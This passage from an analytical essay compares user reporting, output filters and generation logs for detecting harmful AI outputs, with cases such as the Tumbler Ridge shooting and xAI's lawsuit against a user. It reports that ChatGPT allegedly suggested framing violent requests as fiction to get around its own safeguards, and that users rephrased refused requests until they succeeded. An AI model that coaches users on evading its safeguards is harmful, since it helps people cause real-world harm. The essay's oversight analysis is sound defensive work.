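A 1% error rate is tolerable for sorting complaints but too high for punishing people. If a provider receives complaints about 1,000 texts and 600 of them came from somewhere else, the software would wrongly connect about six of those 600 to a customer. Someone should therefore compare the reported text with the recorded one before the provider suspends an account. Short texts need particular care because many people ask for nearly identical birthday greetings or product descriptions.

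### From one report to a whole account

One report can uncover much more if the provider searches the rest of the account. Suppose the 10,000 harmful outputs in the original example, without a filter, come from 500 accounts that make 20 each. Every output has a 1.44% chance of a report that the company acts on. The chance that this happens to at least one of an account's 20 outputs is

1 − (1 − 0.0144)^20 ≈ 0.25

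The company would reach about 126 of the 500 accounts. If its search detected every harmful output in them, it would find about 2,520, compared with the 144 it acted on through reports alone.

Many of those outputs would already have caused harm. Even if the company closed each account immediately after the first successful report, it would prevent only about 1,260 of the 10,000.

The 25% holds only if each output's chance of being reported is independent of what happens to the others. But someone who keeps one picture private probably keeps them all private. The table uses the same 144 successful reports but concentrates them in fewer accounts.

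| Accounts whose outputs anyone might report | Chance per output in those accounts | Accounts reached |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 1.44% | 126 (25%) |
| 150 that share their outputs | 4.8% | 94 (19%) |
| 50 that post publicly | 14.4% | 48 (10%) |

In the last row, the company does very well against people who post in public but never reaches the other 450 accounts. Reports also cluster when the same few friends see every picture.

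Account searches work best against heavy users. If each harmful output has a 1.44% chance of leading to a successful report, an account with 200 of them has about a 94% chance of at least one such report. This helps because a few users can account for much of the abuse, as they did in the Delft study of Grok. But a user can spread his requests over several accounts. If he divides 20 harmful outputs equally among four accounts, each account has only about a 7% chance of a successful report. A report on one account will then lead the company to five outputs but not the other 15, unless a shared payment card or network address connects the accounts.

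### Finding patterns without a report

A log is of little use until someone examines it. Secret Desires stored a vast number of files, but storing them did not help the women in them. Nobody can read an entire log, either. At 700 outputs a day, one reviewer working 250 days a year would need about 57 years to get through the 10 million in the running example.

Software therefore has to choose which records people review. The simplest approach is to count events on each account. If a user asks 30 times for nude pictures of a girl and the model refuses every time, he is likely to continue until something works, even though each refusal looks like a success on its own. A provider that counts refusals can notice the pattern and suspend him before he succeeds.

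Some patterns appear only across many accounts. Clio, a system Anthropic described in December 2024, looks for them without analysts having to read individual conversations. A model writes a short description of each conversation, and software groups similar descriptions. The model then writes a title and summary for each group, with instructions to leave out private details. Clio discards groups that involve too few accounts, and a final automated check removes summaries that might still identify someone.

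In Anthropic's test on almost 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. On real data, it helped the company find a network of automated accounts that were producing text to manipulate search engines. None of the conversations broke the rules, so checking them one by one would have given no reason to block them.

Clio's privacy protection also limits what it can find. It reports only groups and discards small ones, so it would miss one person planning an attack. To find that person, the provider has to examine individual accounts, which gives their owners much less privacy.

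An investigation can also uncover much more than the outputs it starts with. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes one that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a much broader influence operation, built around a website with copied academic work and an index that favoured Russia. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts originating in Russia whose users were promoting a supposed expert community in Israel. The campaign seems to have reached few people, so it might have drawn few complaints, and a reader who complained about one post probably wouldn't have uncovered the rest.

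### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), software that scans for misuse, including signs that someone may be furthering violence, had detected the account, so no user report was needed.

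O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that after the software flagged the account in June 2025, human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to inform the police. OpenAI banned the account but didn't refer it to the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral.

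About a dozen employees at the company debated the case, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper citing The Wall Street Journal. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities, but the leaders decided against it.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that the province alleges the review team recommended a referral to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and management refused. The province argues that one phone call could have prevented the shooting. Other suits blame the company's global affairs team for overruling the recommendation, according to Bond (2026) in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. OpenAI denies those claims, and no court has tested them.

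Outsiders can't easily judge the decision because they can't see most of what the reviewers saw. OpenAI refused to give the province the chat records. In late September, Mother Jones published some alleged details, including that ChatGPT had vividly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and had suggested presenting violent requests as fiction to get around its safeguards. The magazine did not describe its sources, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026).

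Even so, the case shows that a provider can detect an account, store its conversations and have people review them without any warning reaching the police. The ban didn't keep the shooter off ChatGPT either, because she had used a second account. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who return, but it discovered the second account only after her name became public.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for reporting users to the police. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under these criteria the company would have reported the account it banned in June. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of repeat offenders.

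Some of these changes were already several months old when O'Leary wrote, so OpenAI may have made them before the shooting. A company that changes its criteria should also apply the new ones to its old cases, and a log makes that possible. Soon afterwards, the Canadian government asked OpenAI to review a year of flagged messages, according to The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told the minister that reassessments were already under way.

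OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). We can't tell whether 200 is too many or too few without knowing how many accounts OpenAI's reviewers considered, or how many referrals the police thought worth pursuing. Regular reports are due to begin in early 2027.

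A lower threshold also has drawbacks. OpenAI had defended its policy of alerting the authorities only to imminent risks by arguing that broader alerts could cause unintended harm. For example, armed police might come to the home of a novelist who asks detailed questions about a school shooting. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* describes how experts urged caution when the Canadian government threatened a new law after the shooting there.

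### How xAI traced a user it sued

The man xAI sued in July 2026 had allegedly opened accounts under false identities, according to The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. xAI could still describe his activity in detail, presumably from its own records. Moon reports that xAI dates his uploads, made to two accounts, from 8 December 2025 to 18 February 2026 and describes individual requests, including one to undress a girl of about 10 or 11. xAI also says that Grok refused numerous requests and that he kept changing the wording.

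Coverage of the lawsuit doesn't explain how xAI connected the false identities to a real person. The police may have made the connection. CyberTipline reports led investigators to the man, and they arrested him eight days after the last upload, according to the South Carolina Attorney General's Office's *Four Upstate men arrested on Child Sexual Abuse Material charges* (2026). That announcement named him four months before xAI sued, but it doesn't identify who filed the reports. xAI may have filed them and learned his name from the announcement, or it may already have had payment details that identified him. He is presumed innocent of the criminal charges.

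If xAI's version of events is right, the company also missed a chance to act on its records. The uploads continued for ten weeks while refusals accumulated on the two accounts. A rule that suspended users after several refused requests to undress a child could have stopped him much sooner, unless he had opened another account.

xAI says that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent NCMEC 73,604 reports, leading to at least 244 arrests, according to Maruf, in *Elon Musk's xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*. That is about one arrest for every 300 reports. It isn't a success rate, because one person can be the subject of many reports and investigations often take months.

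A company can also have extensive records and pass on very little. According to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), the plaintiff who accuses her stepfather of using Grok to make thousands of images of her also alleges that xAI sent NCMEC only one tip about her. The tip allegedly came in February, after he requested a picture of several men raping her. xAI allegedly included none of the images in the tip and withheld his network address even after officials had asked for it several times. The company didn't respond to a request for comment. If the allegations are true, better record-keeping wouldn't have helped, because xAI already had the information the police needed.

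### What logs cost in privacy

People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a friend, sometimes in the middle of a crisis. A log that could help the provider trace the boy in the example also contains those conversations, and most of the people in it have done nothing wrong. Such material can leak if a company stores it badly, as happened at Secret Desires, MyLovely.AI and Muah.ai.

A company that stores conversations securely may still have to give them to outsiders. In May 2025, a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT outputs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves, which OpenAI normally erases within 30 days. The New York Times wanted the outputs as evidence in its copyright lawsuit against the company. The general duty to save new chats ended that September. In November, the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations,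 with identifying details removed, from users who had no part in the dispute. A second judge upheld that decision in January 2026.

Governments may want the records too. A provider that reports dangerous users to the police will have to decide which governments to trust, because police in some countries would also want to know who has asked about abortion or criticised the president. People who expect the authorities to read their conversations may stop asking for help. A suicidal user who fears a visit from the police might tell the chatbot nothing, and then no safeguard would be triggered.

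A provider can reduce these risks by keeping less data. It could store only fingerprints of most pictures, which would be enough to trace a picture that somebody finds, but not to discover how the user got past the filter. Keeping only the lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning protects privacy much less. Morris and colleagues showed in 2023 that software could reconstruct 92% of short passages word for word from such numbers, so a provider that deleted every conversation but kept the numbers could still leak much of what people had written.

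A provider can also keep suspicious conversations longer than ordinary ones. For example, if Anthropic's systems flagged a conversation, its 2025 privacy rules allowed it to keep the conversation for up to two years and the associated safety scores for up to seven. This protects most users' privacy, but it works only if the filter flags the conversations that will matter later. If the boy's picture didn't trigger a flag, the provider may have deleted it by the time his classmate complains.

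How long to keep ordinary records depends largely on how long people take to report problems. A 30-day log can help with a picture that someone reports within a week, but it would have been useless for the Instagram video, which stayed up for about nine months. Keeping everything for a year would cover far more complaints, but with steady use, a leak would expose about 12 times as many conversations as it would with a 30-day log.

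Some business customers pay for or negotiate zero retention, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts and outputs after processing them. A hospital has good reason to want this for patients' records. But a provider can't later search outputs it didn't keep, and Anthropic has excluded some customers with such agreements from Clio's safety analysis.

When an app's maker buys access to a model, as allegedly happened in the Tennessee case, the provider may log thousands of customers' requests under only the app's account. The app's maker would have to keep its own records to connect a request to a person, and a small company that sells nude pictures may prefer not to keep them.

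### What the law requires providers to keep

The European Union's AI Act requires automatic logs only for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Providers of these systems, and the organisations that use them, must keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the regulation that banned nudification tools postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

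Chatbots and image generators aren't normally high-risk, so the Act doesn't require their providers to store everything they generate. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to document and report serious incidents, but they can report only the incidents they know about. European data protection law discourages long-term storage, because companies may keep personal data only as long as they need it, and people can often ask them to delete it.

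American law covers a narrower set of records. A company that reports child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline must preserve the contents of the report for a year, up from 90 days before 2024. The law has largely let companies decide what to include, and in March NCMEC wrote that many reports lacked enough information for anyone to act on as a result.

China normally requires providers to put a visible label on AI-generated content. Since 1 September 2025, a provider that gives a user an unlabelled version on request has had to keep a log, including who received it, for at least six months. This may let investigators trace a picture even though viewers have no label to warn them that it is AI-made.

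These rules work only if a company is running the model. Stability AI publishes image models that people can download, and the developer of such a model generally can't see what users ask for. If the boy makes the picture on his own computer, he may have the only record of it.

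## What reporting still does well, and how the three methods combine

A company can search its log for outputs that resemble a known problem, but it has to know about the problem first. User reports often provide that first example, and a low reporting rate does much less harm here than when the aim is to remove individual items.

### Why one report can be enough

Suppose a fault in a model causes N harmful outputs, and each has the same chance r of drawing a report, whatever happens to the others. The chance that the company hears about the fault is

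P(at least one report) = 1 − (1 − r)^N

If r is 0.1% and N is 10,000, the chance of at least one report is more than 99.99%, although people report only about 10 of the outputs. There is an even chance that the first report arrives by the 693rd output. If the company repaired the fault at that point, it would prevent more than 9,300 further outputs.

Small faults are much easier to miss. With the same r, a fault that causes only 100 harmful outputs has less than a 10% chance of drawing any report. Companies may also need more than one complaint to tell a fault from a user's mistake. If a company investigates only after five similar reports, it still has about a 97% chance of investigating the fault with 10,000 outputs. For a fault with 1,000 outputs, the chance falls from 63% when one report is enough to about 0.4%.

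The argument fails for outputs that nobody who would object ever sees, because r is then zero, and so is the result, however large N is. An average reporting rate can hide this. Suppose a model has two faults that each cause 5,000 harmful pictures. One affects pictures that people post publicly, and 0.2% of those draw a report. The other affects pictures that stay in private sessions, and nobody reports any. The average rate is still 0.1%, but the company will almost certainly learn of the first fault from reports and will never learn of the second that way.

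### Lessons from drug safety

Medicine regulators have relied on voluntary reports of side effects for decades. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that looked intensively for side effects and then checked how many had reached a reporting system. The median share that went unreported was 94%, and it was still 85% in studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs.

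Reports have nevertheless exposed many dangers. Between 2008 and 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published 603 possible safety problems identified from reports, according to *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022). By December 2021 it had resolved 413 of them, and 78% of those led to regulatory action, usually a change to the drug's label. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) found that case reports were the best available evidence for 330 of the withdrawals.

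These figures don't prove that the reports were right. Of the 57 resolved problems with relevant studies, published research supported the FDA's response in only 17. Regulators also seem to rely less on case reports than they used to. Of the 26 medicines launched between 2000 and 2008 and later withdrawn, case reports were the main evidence for withdrawal in 9.

Discovering a danger didn't always lead to quick action either. The median time from the first reported reaction to the first withdrawal was six years, or three for drugs launched after 1960, and faster reports did not bring faster withdrawals. Regulators withdrew 179 of the 462 products in just one country each. Something similar could happen with AI if one company fixes a fault that other companies' models share.

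Reports work best when a harm is rare and distinctive. Suppose two million people take a drug that causes liver failure in 1 in 10,000 of them. If doctors report 15% of these 200 cases, the regulator receives 30 reports of something that hardly ever happens to otherwise healthy people. Now suppose the drug instead raises the number of heart attacks in the same group from 20,000 to 22,000. It harms ten times as many people, but each doctor sees an ordinary heart attack and has little reason to suspect the drug. Similarly, user reports are more likely to reveal that a chatbot has started insulting its users than that it makes lonely people slightly more likely to stop seeing their friends.

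Drug reports also can't show how common a side effect is. The FDA's database held 32.8 million reports in March 2026 (Lakhan, 2026, *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration Adverse Event Monitoring System*), but it has no reliable figure for how many people took each drug. The arthritis drug Humira had the most reports of any product, which may largely reflect how many people have used it and for how long. An AI provider is in a better position because it can count its model's outputs.

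#### Searching health records

In 2007 Congress told the FDA to actively look for risks as well as wait for reports. The result was Sentinel, a system for searching health records, which officially launched in 2016 after a pilot. The FDA sends an analysis program to insurers and other organisations, which run it on their own records and return only summaries. By April 2024 the records covered 128.7 million currently enrolled people, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025).

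So far Sentinel seems more useful for checking suspicions than for raising them. In one case, a published report described an infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously low during treatment with nadolol, a beta-blocker. The FDA used Sentinel to find out how often children took such drugs and how often low blood sugar followed, then approved new warnings based on this and other evidence. Sentinel's own searches for unsuspected side effects had produced only two statistically significant alerts that prompted an investigation, and the FDA closed both at an early stage. Those searches focused on widely used new drugs and mostly found side effects already known from trials, so there may have been little left to discover.

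It is also unclear how much the 2007 law sped up the FDA's response. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) compared 560 drugs approved before and after the law took effect and found no statistically significant difference in the time to the first safety action. The estimate was imprecise, however, and among drugs that had a safety action within five years, the median time fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. Many of the later drugs reached the market before Sentinel's full launch, so the comparison is a better test of the law as a whole than of Sentinel.

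The FDA says Sentinel complements rather than replaces its other methods. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* notes that many warnings still begin when a clinician decides that an event might be important.

A regulator could apply Sentinel's design to AI by sending the same query to several providers, which would run it on their own logs and return only counts. Users' conversations could stay with the company that stored them. The reporting of drug side effects is harder to copy, because a patient with liver failure sees a doctor who knows about side effects and where to report them, while a woman in a fake picture usually has no such expert to help her.

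### When liability is not enough

Drugs also have to pass trials before companies can sell them, so reports need to catch only what the trials missed. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) explains when society needs safety rules as well as liability, which makes people pay for harm after they cause it. His argument also applies to user reporting, because reporting, like liability, depends on someone coming forward after the harm is done.

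Shavell sees two advantages in liability. Companies often know more than regulators about their own risks and how to reduce them, and courts have to deal only with cases where harm has occurred. But liability gives a company too little reason to be careful if it couldn't afford to pay for all the harm it might cause, or if its victims are unlikely to sue.

Suppose a fake nude does $50,000 worth of harm, and one victim in 100 wins that amount in court. The company can expect to pay $500 per picture, so it has no financial reason to spend $1,000 on preventing one, even though that would avoid $50,000 of harm. A small nudify site that would go bankrupt after losing one lawsuit has even less reason to spend it.

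Shavell concludes that using rules and liability together is generally best. Regulators can then set a lower minimum standard than rules alone would require, because the threat of lawsuits encourages especially risky companies to do more. For image generators, the case for rules is strong because many of the people depicted never find out. The regulator's lack of knowledge is still a problem, since a law that prescribed one kind of filter could soon be out of date. A law that requires effective safeguards but lets companies choose the method avoids this.

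### What only people can supply

A report can contain facts that are in neither the picture nor the log. The most important is whether the person depicted agreed to it, but what the picture means to the people around her can matter as much. Suppose someone uses AI to show a young woman with her arm around a man she isn't related to. A filter would normally be right to let this through. But if her family would punish her for it, the picture could put her in danger, and she may be the only person who can tell the company this.

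Developers can also be wrong about what causes harm. People depicted in obviously fake sexual images still suffer damage to their health and reputation, though one creator of such images argued that a woman could simply say the picture wasn't her. Many of the tools that Ding and Suresh describe put a watermark such as "FAKE" on their images, so a filter that detected only deceptive images would miss them.

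People are also better at noticing problems that nobody thought to test for, as users did with GPT-4o's flattery. Once somebody describes a new problem, the company can write a test for it, search its logs for more examples and train a filter on them.

### Expert reporters

Some organisations report harmful content as part of their work. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, national authorities can recognise organisations with suitable expertise as trusted flaggers, and online platforms must give their reports priority. An authority can withdraw this status from an organisation that sends too many inaccurate reports.

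NCMEC's notices led to removal in 2.6 days on average, while none of the nudity reports in the 2024 audit of X worked. The two kinds of image aren't fully comparable, but the difference suggests that a company responds better when it trusts the sender and the legal position is clear.

However, expert reporters can't inspect private sessions. In the earlier example, only 4% of harmful outputs were posted publicly, so even if trusted flaggers found every public post, they would catch only that 4%.

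Outside researchers can discover some of the private faults because they don't have to wait for a victim. They can ask a model for harmful outputs, or run paired tests like the one for biased salary advice. But according to Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, the terms of leading companies prohibit this kind of safety research, so those who do it risk a ban or even legal action. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter calling for a safe harbour to protect people who test AI systems in good faith.

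Companies have responded to some extent. In January HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws, published a standard set of protections for researchers, but these help only at companies that adopt them. In March OpenAI (2026) started a reward programme for safety and abuse problems that don't count as security flaws.

Many other companies had no suitable channel. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI companies and found that 36% gave outsiders no way to report a vulnerability. Only 48 mentioned AI-related vulnerabilities in their policies. Policies that addressed attempts to copy a model accepted such reports 90% of the time, compared with 45% for harmful outputs and 17% for false statements a model makes up.

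Most of the public AI incidents that Piao and colleagues examined involved harmful content, the kind of problem companies were least willing to accept reports about. Companies may be reluctant partly because engineers can close a particular security hole but often can't fix harmful outputs with a single repair. Reward programmes do work for ordinary software, where earlier research found that they bring in more reports, often at a lower cost than in-house security work.

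Even experts have trouble finding the right reporting form. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI and found that many researchers didn't know about the existing options. Only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports, and only one gave guidance on child sexual abuse material. Researchers need that guidance because making such an image to prove that a model can produce it may be a crime.

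Recipients also rarely share reports. If one trick defeats the safeguards of five companies' models, the person who discovers it may have to fill in five different forms. Longpre and colleagues designed a single form that can send a report to several developers and incident databases at once. This saves work for people who already intend to report, but each company still has to investigate and fix its own model.

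### How the three methods compare

| | User reporting | Filtering before delivery | Generation log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Someone who sees the output and objects, then the recipient's staff | The provider | The provider, once it has a reason to search |
| What it can use | Consent, context and effects, for outputs that somebody has seen | The prompt, any upload and the output, in every session | Whatever the provider has stored, across accounts |
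| Delay | Hours to years after the harm | None, if it blocks the output | Minutes to months after delivery |
| Main error | Nobody reports most harmful outputs | It blocks harmless outputs and can't verify consent | Nobody searches the right records, or the provider has deleted them |
| Privacy cost | The complainant may have to show a stranger the image and prove who she is | Software examines everyone's prompts and pictures | Private conversations remain in storage, where they can leak |

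In the running example, a filter stops 9,500 of 10,000 harmful outputs. If reporting has its usual coverage of 1.44%, it leads to action on about 7 of the remaining 500, which leaves 493.

That calculation assumes that reporting works as well on the 500 as it did on the original 10,000. It probably doesn't, because outputs that are hard for a filter to recognise can be hard for people too. Both a filter and a patient are more likely to miss subtly wrong medical advice than an obvious threat. If people are half as likely to recognise the remaining outputs as harmful, the 7 falls to between 3 and 4. Users who work hard to get around a filter may also be careful about who sees the result. If the chance that an objector sees an output is 0.048 instead of 0.3, as in the example with private sessions and chat groups, the 7 falls to about 1.

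The methods sometimes make different mistakes, so combining them helps. For example, a woman who sees a picture of herself knows at once whether she agreed to it. But reporting would deal with only 9 of the 500 outputs, even if everyone who saw one recognised the harm.

A good filter also makes valid reports harder to find. Without a filter, the company in the example receives about four mistaken reports for each valid one. With the filter, it receives only 12 valid reports and about 989 mistaken ones, or 82 mistaken reports for each valid one. Reviewers who reject almost every report they read may start to reject valid ones too.

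Reports become much more useful if the company uses them to search its log and improve its filter. Suppose the 500 outputs that get past the filter each month come from 50 faults, with 10 outputs each. Each fault has about a 13.5% chance of leading to at least one successful report in a month, so the company would discover 6 or 7 of the faults. By searching the log for similar outputs, it could find about 67 harmful outputs, instead of the 7 it would find from reports alone. It could then correct the filter so that those faults cause no harmful outputs the next month.

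If every correction works and no new faults appear, only about 88 of the 500 harmful outputs a month will remain after a year. But suppose half of the faults affect only private sessions and never draw a report, while the others draw twice as many reports as before. The average reporting rate is the same, but about 257 harmful outputs a month will remain, nearly all of them in private sessions. To find those, the company has to test the model itself, pay outsiders to test it, or check samples of its log.

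### Models on a user's own computer

When people run a model on their own computers, its developer can't filter or log the outputs. The developer can remove sexual images from the training data before releasing the model, but users can train it further on whatever they like. Ding and colleagues cite a count of almost 35,000 versions of open models that people had adapted for deepfakes, most of them for sexual images.

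Ding and Suresh point out that users of some older programs supply only a photograph, so methods that check prompts, such as blocking forbidden words, don't apply. One such program, FaceSwap, has rules against sexual content but no technical barrier to making it.

User reports can still help if they target the adapted model. The model file is often on a public website even when the pictures people make with it are private, so a stranger can find it and report it. Removing one file that generates pictures of a particular woman could prevent more abuse than removing a hundred pictures of her. But people who already have the file can keep using it or upload it elsewhere. After Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, users moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, another site for sharing AI models.

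Companies that provide technical services can put pressure on nudify websites. An Indicator audit cited by Ding and colleagues found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery to 62 of 85 such sites. MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025 after a provider it depended on withdrew its service. A program on someone's own computer doesn't need a web host, so such pressure can stop new downloads but not the use of existing copies.

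The law then has to deal mainly with the person who made the picture. That is already the usual approach in the United States, where only 5 of the 63 state laws that Ding and colleagues reviewed explicitly target technology companies. But the police can't enforce such a law unless they learn about the picture. If the boy posts it, the host platform can check the upload and his classmate may be able to report it. If he makes it on his laptop and only shows his friends the screen, no company handles the picture, and one of those friends would have to tell a teacher or the police.
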